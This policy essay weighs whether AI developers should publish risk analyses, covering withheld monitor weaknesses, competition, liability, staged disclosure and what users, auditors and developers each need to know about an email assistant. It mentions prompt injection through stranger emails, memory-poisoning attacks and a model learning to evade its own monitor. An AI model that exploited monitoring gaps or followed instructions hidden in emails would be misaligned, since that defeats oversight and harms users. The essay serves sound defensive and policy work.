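The attacker might also be a future model. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of its public risk report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model trained on public web pages might otherwise learn how to avoid its own monitor. A monitor that works only while the model does not know about its gaps is fragile, since a capable model may discover them anyway. Withholding the list is still sensible while engineers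 close the gaps. This does not justify hiding that the monitoring has gaps, and the public report discloses that it does.

### Helping competitors

An analysis may reveal how a company trains its models or how much computing power it uses. Competitors could copy this, and the company would lose an advantage it had paid for. Another concern is that publication could speed up AI development. Anthropic told METR that the information it redacted "could accelerate other AI developers". If faster development is itself dangerous, publishing evidence about the danger could increase it.

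Hall and colleagues reply to the commercial argument for privacy that companies long made the same case against openness in computer security. Openness increased anyway and does not appear to have seriously harmed the industry. This history is a weaker reply to the argument about acceleration because, as they acknowledge, computer security has never developed as fast as AI.

The subject of the analysis matters more. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and development, so trade secrets were hard to avoid. An analysis of the email assistant would mostly cover its tools, permissions, approval rules and failure rates, which would do little to help a rival train a better model. Competition can justify removing particular passages from such an analysis, but not withholding all of it.

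There are also good reasons to want competitors to read about safeguards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that AI companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private. Their researchers learn about each other's methods mainly from public papers, system cards and risk reports, which often lack the detail needed to copy a method. If a company keeps an effective safeguard secret, its competitors' users don't benefit from it.

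Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's report included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it used.

### Lawsuits and worried customers

A written list of known dangers could hurt a company in court by showing that it knew about a problem before someone was harmed. It could also drive customers to a competitor that has the same problem but doesn't disclose it. Both risks give the company a motive to publish as little as it can. Anthropic's statement about evaluators mentions neither risk, so this explanation is an inference.

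Keeping the analysis private gives a company little protection against lawsuits, since a court may order it to hand over internal documents. A company worried about this might not write the analysis at all, which would leave its engineers less informed.

A warning can also protect the company that gives it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced a standard label for features whose risks the industry cannot yet fully control. OpenAI's help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, adds that these features fall outside the company's standard warranties and that users should turn them on only if they understand and accept the risks. Whether a court would uphold those terms depends on the country and the case, but OpenAI evidently sees some legal advantage in telling users about risks. However, a company can get this protection from a broad warning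 that tells users very little.

The fear of losing customers is more reasonable when competitors publish nothing. Hall and colleagues observe that harm from computer systems is often hard to see, so users rarely demand openness and companies have little incentive to offer it. They suggest that regulation may help. If every developer had to publish the same basic facts, candor alone would no longer make one look more dangerous than its competitors.

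### Whether users could use it

Another argument for withholding the analysis is that publishing it would take effort and help almost nobody, because most users could not understand a data-flow diagram or an attack tree, and many would ignore a simple warning.

Evidence on users' behaviour partly supports this argument. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and developers who knew of security problems with agents were more likely to approve risky actions without close review. OpenAI's labels might work better, because they appear on the screen where a user decides whether to turn a feature on. In Codex, for example, the label for network access comes with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. A user makes that decision once, whereas approving individual actions requires attention every time.

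But OpenAI's announcement and help page give no figures on whether people who see the label make different choices, so it is unclear whether the labels change behaviour or only record that a warning was given. OpenAI could find out by showing some new users the current label and others a version with a measured failure rate, then comparing how many in each group turn on network access and how many restrict it to a few websites.

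Even if few users read the analysis, they can benefit when experts do. Hall and colleagues compare this to encryption, which protects people who don't know how it works because specialists examined the methods and engineers built the good ones into ordinary products. They call such arrangements public trust mechanisms, and other examples include building certification and drug testing. If users would not understand the analysis, that is therefore a reason to give them a plain summary and give the full version to people who can check it.

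### Analysis that nobody requires

The simplest explanation for many of the blanks in the AI Agent Index is that no law required the developer to publish anything, or that the developer had nothing to publish. Both are inferences, since a blank entry looks the same in either case. The lack of a legal duty explains a company's silence, but it does not show that silence is better for anyone else.

If nobody did the analysis, users have even more reason to want to know, so that they can keep the agent away from anything important until someone does it. A developer could also fill much of the gap with little effort. Hall and colleagues explain that people in computer security generally treat the threat model as part of a product's specification, because it states what the product does and does not protect against. AI developers have made more progress on describing what their systems can do safely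 than on describing the limits of that safety. For the email assistant, a useful statement of those limits could be a single sentence: "This product cannot reliably ignore instructions hidden in emails from strangers."

Developers that publish a lot have gaps too. Cotra argues that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and that most existing claims are too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, more auditing would not be enough, because companies and outside researchers first need to produce much more evidence.

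### The case for disclosure

One argument for disclosure is that a user who gives an assistant access to a mailbox has not really consented to the risk unless they know that a stranger's email might direct the assistant. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its labels, writing that users should be able to decide whether and how to use risky features. But the user can't consent for the colleagues and customers whose messages are also in the mailbox, and an employer may have chosen the assistant for everyone.

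Disclosure also lets users limit the permissions they grant. If Railway had made clear that PocketOS's token could delete live data, PocketOS could have replaced the token with a narrower one, or at least stored it more carefully, without needing to understand how a language model works.

Outsiders can also correct mistakes. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people's answers to similar surveys were often inaccurate. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right, but readers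 learned that part of the evidence for it was weak.

The remaining benefit of publication, comparison between products, would require developers to run the same tests or let an independent organisation run them. Auto mode's miss rates ranged from about 6% to 81% depending on the test, so a buyer who compared one developer's best figure with another's worst would learn nothing useful.

### Disclosure in stages

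Security researchers have developed a compromise between secrecy and full publication, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, then publishes it after a delay. The delay gives the developer time to protect users, and publication informs everyone affected and helps other designers avoid the same mistake. Many companies encourage such reports by paying for them.

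The handling of EchoLeak broadly followed this pattern, since Microsoft fixed the flaw before it was announced publicly. But the approach works best when a fix exists. Nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection, so waiting for a complete fix could mean never telling users. According to Hall and colleagues, some people have suggested biosecurity as a better model for AI than computer security for this kind of reason, because vulnerabilities in biosecurity are also hard to fix. For agents, it makes sense to announce the general weakness and any precautions at once, and to delay only the details of a working attack.

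Someone who finds a flaw may also not know whom to tell. A flaw in an agent could involve the model's developer, the company that built the harness and the supplier of a tool, and each may think another should fix it. Hall and colleagues reported in January 2025 that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibited or discouraged the research needed to find such flaws. Some researchers had been told to redact parts of their findings.

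Aviation is a model for what to do after an accident. Bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes and publish the causes so that other airlines and manufacturers can avoid similar ones. US law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which reduces the legal risk of disclosing what went wrong.

AI companies have started to publish something similar. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which led its competitor Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests for the same kind of problem. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three incidents it had found, explained how they had happened and encouraged other companies to do similar reviews. But a company that investigates itself also decides what to publish, so METR's separate investigation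 of the Hugging Face break-in is closer to the aviation model.

Outside evaluators can also see confidential evidence before anything goes wrong, as METR did at Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Cotra adds that they should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they published only a verdict, readers could not judge how well they had investigated, and a company could more easily choose a friendly evaluator.

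### Sorting the analysis of the email assistant

The developer of the email assistant could divide its analysis according to what each reader can do with it.

| Reader | What they need | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee and their firm | What the assistant can read, whom it can write to, what it does without asking, which actions are irreversible, how a stranger could misuse it, and how often safeguards fail in tests | Restrict its permissions, check its memory or decide not to use it |
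| An auditor | The full diagram and list of threats, the risks the designers chose to accept, the test methods and results, and a copy of the assistant to attack | Check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions |
| The developer only | Live credentials, working attacks it has not yet blocked, the classifier's weights and the secret test cases | Run, test and repair the assistant |

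A single finding may need different versions for different readers, as with Microsoft's memory-poisoning experiment. An employee who uses the assistant needs to know that a stranger's email can plant a lasting instruction in its notes, how to inspect those notes and how to block outside addresses. An auditor also needs to know that the attack worked much more often when the assistant was told to check its memory before every reply, because the version on sale may be told to do the same. The developer should keep the exact wording of a working attack email private until that email no longer works.

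The auditor does not need to know every secret. For instance, an auditor can check that the assistant's credentials grant only limited access by trying to perform forbidden actions through the assistant, without seeing the keys.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the rule for when the assistant asks for approval, because both employees and attackers can use it. The developer should still tell employees the rule, because otherwise they cannot know what the assistant may do without their approval, and an attacker may get the rule anyway by asking the assistant. If publishing the rule would make theft easy, the developer should change the design, for example by having the harness block email to unfamiliar addresses.
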